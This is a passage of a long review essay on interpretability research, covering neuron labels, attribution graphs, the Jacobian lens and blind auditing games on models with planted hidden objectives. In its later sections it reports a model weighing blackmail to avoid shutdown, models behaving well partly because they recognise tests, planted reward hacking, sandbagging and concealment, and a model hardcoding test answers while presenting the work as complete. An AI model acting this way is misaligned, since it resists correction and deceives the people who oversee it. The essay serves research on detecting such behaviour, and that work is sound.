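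Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. The neuron has one job if an auditor ignores these weak activations, but may have several related jobs if the auditor includes them. Cammarata acknowledges that his score depends on this threshold and on what a person regards as one thing. He says he would have preferred not to give a single score, but early reviewers wanted a rough number. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

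The audit also sets a lower standard than the 2023 score did, because a neuron can have one main job while its label fails to predict much of its activity, as in the Titanic example. Neuron labels need the kind of test that Huang and colleagues applied in 2023 before anyone can rely on them to detect a problem. In November 2026 Neuronpedia, a site for browsing the insides of models, put 8.6 million neurons from nine models online with 1.3 million explanations, so outsiders can now check the labels.

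### How many neurons a token needs

The essay promised a technical companion, which appeared on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) claims that neurons are sparse, predictable, and can be described concisely. The five authors, all from Goodfire, include Cammarata. They break a neuron's activity down by the small circuits that produce it, then group those circuits into modes, the distinct situations in which the neuron is active. One neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. An AI agent writes the descriptions, and the evaluation includes simulation, as in 2023, and writing new inputs. They also compare neurons with random directions in the activations.

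The sparsity result comes from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. At each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. Keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons (7.8%) raised the loss by only 2.9%. They did not change the shared expert, a block that processes every token.

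All of those sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a follow-up posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 November, covers 23 open models. It is the pseudonymous group's first post there, and nobody has reviewed it. The group reversed the test by fixing the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

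| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Larger models also start from a lower loss, so 2.9% allows them less additional error in absolute terms, which may explain part of the rise.

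The group also questioned the 7.8%. If the shared expert is included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons in the model Goodfire tested, or 12% if all of them are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard method made neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't run that check on the model Goodfire tested.

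These results don't test whether neurons have one main job, so the post's title claims more than its data support. The group says a labelling study will follow. The numbers do matter for anyone who wants a full account of how a model handles one token, because even with perfect labels, 286,000 neurons per token would be far too many for a person to read through.

### Small groups with one task

Explaining a single behaviour takes fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), another Goodfire paper, then searched for such groups of neurons without choosing the behaviours first.

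Researchers ran ten million passages through Llama-3.1-8B and estimated each neuron's influence on the predicted next token by multiplying its activation by how sensitive the prediction was to it. They linked neurons that were influential on the same passages more often than expected by chance, and an algorithm sorted the linked neurons into groups of up to 128. They then tested each group on ten million other passages. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction, removing nearly all the neurons in the same layers also changed it, and keeping the group while removing the others left it almost unchanged.

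After "an", one group of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential" with a probability of 0.75, but without the six neurons its top choice is "crucial". The researchers then kept only these six of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers, plus four others that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of passages. The probability of the model's top choice changed by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.42 when they removed the six.

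Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference, because the others compensated, much as backup heads did in GPT-2 small. A researcher who tested neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. But in another group, which copies a name from earlier in the text, a single neuron was critical.

Some group explained the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of the test passages, compared with 3% for random groups. When a group had to account for at least twelve layers, the 10.3% fell to 3.3%. The true figures could be higher, because Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last token of each passage and their search could have missed groups. Most of what they found is simple. Common phrases made up 42.3% of the groups they classified, while retrieval and computation together made up 3.7%. These behaviours may be easier to find than anything resembling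 an aim, because they appear more often in the data.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Most neuron labels describe the inputs that activate a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) instead examines what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel.

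That neuron's output does one thing, although the neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs and an automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less in the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

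Their 1% and Cammarata's 90% support each other only loosely, because the first is about outputs and the second is about neurons' jobs as an auditor describes them. Both leave out information an inspector would want, since knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't show which John the model is representing, or why.

The practical results resemble those for dictionaries. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by the passages that activated them and by their outputs. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as trained methods, whereas dictionary features did worse than trained methods in AxBench.

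### What the critics dispute

Reactions to the essay depended partly on whether people worked in interpretability. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that much of the excitement came from OpenAI staff outside the field, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, called the essay fine. In their November survey, Barez and colleagues still described individual neurons as often polysemantic.

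Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata argues in the essay that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer, who hasn't yet found a good explanation. This argument can excuse any failure to find one, so it needs a limit on how broad a "single meaning" may be, or a test on new inputs like the one Huang and colleagues used.

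Eliezer Yudkowsky responded with a parable and did not accept the conclusions, according to IBTimes UK, although Mowshowitz interprets him as having become very slightly more hopeful. The essay bears on his 2022 claim that an AI's concepts would not translate into human thinking. Cammarata describes one neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. He says neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common he has found. These concepts are odd but easy to understand, so if the labels are accurate, they count against Yudkowsky's claim for current models. Any untranslatable concepts, though, would be in the 2 to 4% of neurons that nobody understands.

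Nanda's other objection, which concerns safety more directly, was that we may understand some of what a neuron does but can hardly guarantee a complete picture. He gave the newspaper the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has about 459,000 neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs, so nobody could check every combination by hand.

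Cammarata expects each part of a network that researchers understand to make other parts easier to understand, as each solved word in a crossword constrains its neighbours. He argues that a whole network may therefore be easier to understand than the parts people care about most. He thinks a concept such as deception probably has finer components, which researchers would miss if they searched for it directly. He suggests that this could be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the idea highly speculative. It also depends on the early labels being right, because a wrong label could mislead researchers about neighbouring parts. If the shares he gives for Qwen3-32B held in Llama-3.1-8B, between 18,000 and 37,000 poles would still have no explanation.

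## Tracing computation inside large models

Attribution graphs are meant to show how a network's parts work together, which labels for single neurons or features leave out. Each graph traces the steps by which a model turned one prompt into one output token. Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

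### A readable stand-in for the neurons

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a network but does not show what the network does with them. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation. It takes the same input as a block of neurons and learns to produce the block's output, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers can then replace the neurons with the transcoder.

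Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the neuron block at that layer and at every later one. For layer 3, the rebuilt output is:

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here a₁ is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, and D₁₃ holds the directions those features write into layer 3. When a model repeats a step over several layers, one such feature can represent all the repeats, which shortens the graphs. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

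Swapping a model's neurons for these features produces a "replacement model", which is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because the group left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the exact difference between the original model's output and the transcoder's at every layer, as an "error node" that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns. The outputs then match exactly by construction. The researchers compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation is exact at that point but diverges from the curve elsewhere. To find out whether the two models work in the same way, researchers have to change something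 in both and compare the effects.

Copying the attention patterns also makes the arithmetic simple. The influence of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of the influences on it. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, so it contributes 2. If a "state" feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes −0.4, the total is 2.6, most of it from "Dallas". The graph's points are the features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs, and its lines are the influences between them.

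About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. Pruning keeps the points and lines that most influence the output. It typically removes 90% of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, leaving hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines. Researchers then group related features by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well enough.

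### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital, or memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found both a path through Texas and a shortcut in the graph. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital both lead to features that promote "Austin". The shortcut goes from Dallas towards Austin without passing through Texas.

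The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its account on the original model. They set each group of features to a negative multiple of its usual strength and observed the effect on the others. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "name a capital" features almost unchanged, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "name a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

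The most convincing test changed the middle step. The group identified features for California using a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Nothing in the prompt mentions California, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the answer. The model must have been using the Texas features as an input to a more general procedure for finding capitals.

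The test doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. It also relied on strong interventions, and even stronger ones when the group swapped in some places that are not American states. Some of the agreement between graph and model was automatic, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which forces effects before that layer to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, and they fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any effects.

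### Planned rhymes and two-track sums

The group asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The group had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the likely ending, but only when the group did this at the line break. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

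Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, somewhere near 92, and another determines that the last digit is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", and the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" produced 91, when the same logic (6 + 6) predicts 92, and the group warns against reading too much into such matches.

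The graph also contains features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9. A network of this kind needs them as an intermediate layer because it cannot detect a sum in one step. A feature adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second and is active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature meant to detect sums of 5 is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, paired differently, so at least one of them must also pass the threshold. The feature would then wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

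When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. It presumably learned this description from people's explanations in its training text, separately from learning how to add. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 doubted that users in 2028 would know a system's "true reasons", and this is a small, well-documented case of a model giving a false account of how it reached a correct answer.

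### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. The group calls them a biased sample and says even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic said in its announcement that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts only tens of words long. If each graph took three hours and one in four succeeded, each informative graph would take twelve hours.

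Attention is the largest gap in principle. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem with an acronym. Asked to finish the abbreviation of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, the model writes "DAG", and the graph traces each letter back to its word. The word "National" appears to have little effect. The researchers suspect that it directs attention to the other words, which their method cannot detect. This could be a serious omission in safety work, where an inspector may want to know why a model attended to one instruction rather than another. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the graphs to explain part of this by splitting a head's attention to a token into contributions from pairs of features.

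A graph also covers just one prompt. To describe the model on all prompts, researchers would need the fixed connections between features, but interference makes these hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, many led to unrelated concepts. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together gave a much more sensible list. However, the ranking then depends heavily on how often features are active together, and some connections with tiny weights rose to the top.

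Anthropic released the tools in 2025, with examples from two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode then jointly published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. Ameisen and colleagues had also said that neurons could replace the transcoder, which would remove the error nodes. Arora and colleagues found small neuron circuits, which suggests that this is practical.

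### Reading activations as words

Each attribution graph takes much work and explains only one output. Other methods aim to describe in words what an activation contains. The oldest is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020. At its last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This works well near the end of the network and poorly near the start, because layers do not all store information in the same format.

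The tuned lens, from 2023, corrects for differences in how layers represent information. It learns an adjustment for each layer that makes the reading match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, which makes it less useful for studying intermediate steps. For example, to complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must work out "spider" before it can answer 8. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that on prompts like this, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate step.

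Lists of single tokens are crude, so other researchers train language models to describe activations in sentences. LatentQA, from 2024, records a model's activations while the model follows an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and trains a copy of the model to answer questions about the instruction from the activations alone. Activation oracles, from late 2025, are trained on a broader mix of tasks. They could recover information that fine-tuning had added to a model, although their training had included no fine-tuned models. The natural-language autoencoder approach trains one network to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from the description.

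It is hard to tell whether an answer is read from the activations or guessed, because the network that answers the questions is itself a fluent language model and can easily produce a plausible answer. During training, the researchers know the right answers because they wrote the hidden instructions, but nobody knows the right answer when the question is whether a model has a secret aim. Rebuilding the activation from the description gives a check that doesn't require a known answer. But it tests the description as a whole, so a false sentence can remain in a good description if the rebuilding network ignores it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can express ideas their own cannot, but warn that they take more resources and are more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the activations.

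Researchers can test any of these methods as they tested the Dallas graph, by changing the activation as the words suggest and predicting what the model will do. Few have done so on the scale of the Gurnee paper.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic published the paper in July 2026. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, asks which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. A small change to the activation h at some layer causes a change in the residual stream at the final layer, for that token and the ones after it. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in a thousand texts to get one table J for each layer. A reading then takes two steps:

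1. Multiply J by h, to convert the activation into the format of the final layer.
2. Apply the model's own output table to the result, and rank the tokens by score.

A toy example shows what the first step adds. Suppose the output table maps (1, 0) to "the" and (0, 1) to "spider", and the later layers on average turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). If a middle layer contains (1, 0), the logit lens gives "the", while the J-lens first converts it to (0, 1) and gives "spider". The J-lens uses an average over texts because a single text would show only how the model used the activation there, not what the activation generally disposes the model to say.

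Each token in the vocabulary thus gets a direction at each layer. The group calls the part of an activation that a few of these directions, usually 25 at most, can account for the J-space. On the prompt about webs, "spider" appears in the middle layers although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The group then swapped the amounts of the activation along the "spider" and "ant" directions, so an activation with 3 units along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant" would end up with 0.5 and 3, with everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

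Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the middle step for a random alternative of the same kind made the matching answer the model's top-ranked output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swaps of the answer, so the model was using the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction contained a trace of "8" and the swap replaced the answer directly.

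To test whether the J-space is special, the group built concept representations by other means, split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and tried swapping with each part.

| Experiment | Success means | J-lens directions | Part inside the J-space | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model was asked to think of | The swapped-in item is among the five likeliest outputs | 88% | 59% | 5% |
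| Answering a two-step question | The answer that fits the swapped-in step ranks first | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance in the first experiment's representations and 10 to 15% in the second's, yet it produced most of the effect. The 28% fell to 6% when the group held the relevant J-space readings at their original values, so much of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space. The naming result partly follows from the method, since the J-lens finds directions by their effect on words. The result for two-step questions is better evidence, because the method doesn't guarantee that a model reasons with the same directions it uses to speak.

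The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of them can access. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function, but take no position on whether models have experiences. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary that Anthropic invited from two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. They had exchanged questions with Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, while the workspace paper was still being revised, partly in response to them. Their scrutiny probably improved the paper, but it doesn't replace repeating the experiments, which outsiders can't do on Claude's internals. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model.

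### What runs outside the J-space

The J-lens misses part of a model's computation, though no single number measures how much. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The lens shows almost nothing intelligible in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly shows the next token.

Researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token in Sonnet 4.5, except those for words the model was about to say, and the effect depended on the task. The model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. On two-step questions, the heaviest version of the intervention reduced its accuracy to near zero, and on translation, summaries and sonnets it did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could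 store intermediate results in its output.

As with a probe, finding a concept in a J-lens reading doesn't show that the model is using it. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the group swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the language was French when asked to name it, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens both when the model continued the text and when it answered questions, but only the answers depended on it.

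The other experiment showed the reverse. The model continued a passage whose lines were all roughly the same length, and it broke its own lines at about the right place. It must have kept track of the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens until the group asked how long a line was. Swapping the forties for the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65, but it had no effect on where the model broke its lines. Across eleven passages, the model used the character count, but the count appeared in the J-lens only when someone asked about it.

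The swaps often failed. The group replaced one concept with another across sixteen kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent, and the answers changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were concentrated where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, so the model may store such concepts in directions that match no single word. The lens has one direction per token, so it shows "prompt injection" (an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input) as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" would appear as the same list whatever the model had concluded about them.

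### Silent assessments, and training them

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. Early on, the J-lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the group removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the rate at which the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of runs in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 to 13.

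The finding means that some of the model's good conduct in behavioural tests depended on recognising the test. The model still refused in 93% of runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognition was only part of the reason. The group also used the lens on models with planted faults and in a pre-release audit of a model.

The strongest support for the group's account comes from a prediction that would be surprising without it. If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to speak, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted. The group took ten thousand unfinished tasks, added a question asking the model to reflect, and trained Haiku 4.5 on answers that drew on ethical principles, but not on the tasks themselves. One test measured whether the model admits that an earlier step had fabricated a software bug, scored from 0 (full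 admission) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). Its score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though the test did not include the reflection question. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" had become more common in the J-lens, and removing the directions for those words returned the score to 0.22. On a second test, about secret instructions to mislead users, removing the same directions reversed only part of the improvement.

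The same experiment complicates the use of the lens for inspection, because training a model this way alters the representations an inspector would later read. Yudkowsky's warning about training against a detector applies if the words improve more than the behavior. On the fabrication test both improved, and the group could tell because it measured behavior separately. Developers can't make that check for an aim that appears only in untested circumstances.

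Gurnee and colleagues point out that a harmful behaviour might become automatic if training reinforced it often enough. The model would then carry it out the same way it breaks lines of text, without any sign of it in the J-space. They do not claim that inspecting the J-space is enough to monitor a model, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there.

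## Blind tests on models with planted goals

Researchers can measure how often an inspection would find a hidden objective by holding an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another team investigates the model without knowing what the objective is. These games are the closest experimental evidence on goal verification, because researchers can check the investigators' answers against the known objective.

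### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known game appeared in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Amodei appears to have based his forecast partly on this game. The planted objective was a form of reward hacking, or earning a high score in training in ways the developers did not intend. The designers trained the model on documents describing the behaviour, then trained it to conceal the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective.

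Three successes in four trials give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99%. The same people couldn't repeat the test to narrow that range because they already knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that recruiting enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible.

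*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. The game used ten models and a single team of auditors, and its designers say it provides no quantitative guarantees. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, talking to the models was not enough to identify the sandbaggers. Sparse autoencoders, probes and fuzzing (adding random noise to activations) showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The designers warn that this is not blind detection. Someone who has that information can keep adjusting a tool until it picks out the right models.

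### Auditors that can start afresh

An AI agent can take the same blind test many times, because it starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. In July 2025 Anthropic described an investigator agent that could chat with a model, search the model's training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one example, the agent used the interpretability tools to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess.

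The agent solved the Marks game in 13% of its runs. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. More attempts would help even without better reasoning. If each run has an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs will succeed about 43% of the time, although someone still has to recognise which report is right.

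The researchers concluded that interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data were both key to winning, but outside auditors usually have neither. The researchers also developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so the results may look better than they would on a new model.

### Asking a model for its secret

Auditors who can only exchange text with a model can do more than ask it questions. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. In user-turn sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message. Marks and colleagues suggested that this might work because a model learns to keep secrets mainly in its role as the assistant.

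*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared these tools with internal ones on three kinds of model. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second obeys an encoded instruction in its prompt but refuses to decode it. The third gives advice that fits the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret.

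When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and user-turn sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped in both cases, but less. No method worked well for the secret word, partly because training had strongly suppressed that exact word. Asking for it in another language improved the results.

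According to the group, internal tools did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations when the auditor reads them. The secrets did appear in readings taken on ordinary prompts, where the model had to use them. The same readings from the original models, before they were trained on the secrets, gave no benefit for the word or the gender, so the tools were detecting what the researchers had planted.

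### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters users, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it, documents about the behaviour or example conversations, with two ways of training the model not to confess. The stronger method penalised confessions, while the weaker one only trained the model on replies that revealed nothing.

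An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool, always with ordinary chat available. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success across all models |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with help from a second model | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling, with help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with help | 51.6% |
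| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without help | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty, an internal tool | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without any chat format. "Help" means a second model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results. The three best tools only converse with the model.

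How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On average, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, but changed it by less than one percentage point for models trained on conversations with the same concealment. With the stronger concealment, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained models. The conversation-trained models with stronger concealment were the hardest group, and no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat on them by more than 2.1 points.

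Internal tools clearly helped in some cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the model discussed specific laws. In the document-trained model with weaker concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With sparse autoencoders, it succeeded in 8 runs, after features about AI governance prompted it to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. Two tools that relied on conversation rather than the model's internals did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

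### Useful evidence that did not help

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but didn't improve the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several causes, including that agents often ignored a tool or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, agents never used it, and when prefilling they often supplied words the model would have said anyway.

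A tool can also mislead the agent using it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without the summaries, and half of the agents that read them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

In another case, the agent saw relevant evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code and presenting the result as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The feature's label may well have been correct, but it described the subject matter, and the agent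 needed to know how the model behaved.

Some of this gap is due to the agent's limitations, and a better agent might close it. The researchers found that help in using a tool matters as much as the tool itself, though they say this may change as agents become more capable. But a better agent may also get more from plain conversation, so it is unclear which kind of tool would benefit more.

### Experiments that favoured internal tools

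*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that its oracle beat every earlier internal tool on tests with secret-keeping models, and matched or beat the best conversational methods on two of three tasks.

The most informative partial reversal came in April 2026, when Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues pointed out in *Pando* that many comparisons don't control for how much a model will reveal in conversation. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input had ten labelled fields, and each rule used one to four of them. In a scenario about breaking a safety policy, for example, the model might say yes when oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70.

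The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their real rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to give a confident explanation that named the wrong fields. A language model received ten decisions from one of these models, plus the output of one tool, and wrote its best guess at the rule. A second model used that guess to predict further decisions. A simple baseline, "rule search", looked through possible decision rules for ones that matched the ten decisions.

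| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model says when prompted to explain | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (internal) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder (internal) | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens (internal) | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing (internal) | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
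| Rule search, with no language model | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the models worked best when they explained themselves truthfully, and relevance patching worked best when they gave no explanation or a false one. Relevance patching is one of several gradient-based methods, which estimate how much the gap between "yes" and "no" would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The other internal tools gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

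Zhong and colleagues also investigated why the tools differed. Every field appears in every input, so a tool that shows what the model represents will show oversight and logging whether or not the rule uses them. The programming feature that didn't reveal the cheating had the same problem. Gradient scores distinguished the fields in the rule from the others fairly well, while sparse-autoencoder scores did no better than chance.

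The advantage was small, though larger for finding the right fields than for predicting decisions. It was greatest when the investigator had few examples, reaching about ten points with only three decisions. On models that gave false explanations, rule search came within 0.2 points of relevance patching without using any internals, but it benefited unfairly from prior knowledge that the rule was a decision tree. An AI agent spent about 25 hours trying to improve on gradient methods and found only modest gains.

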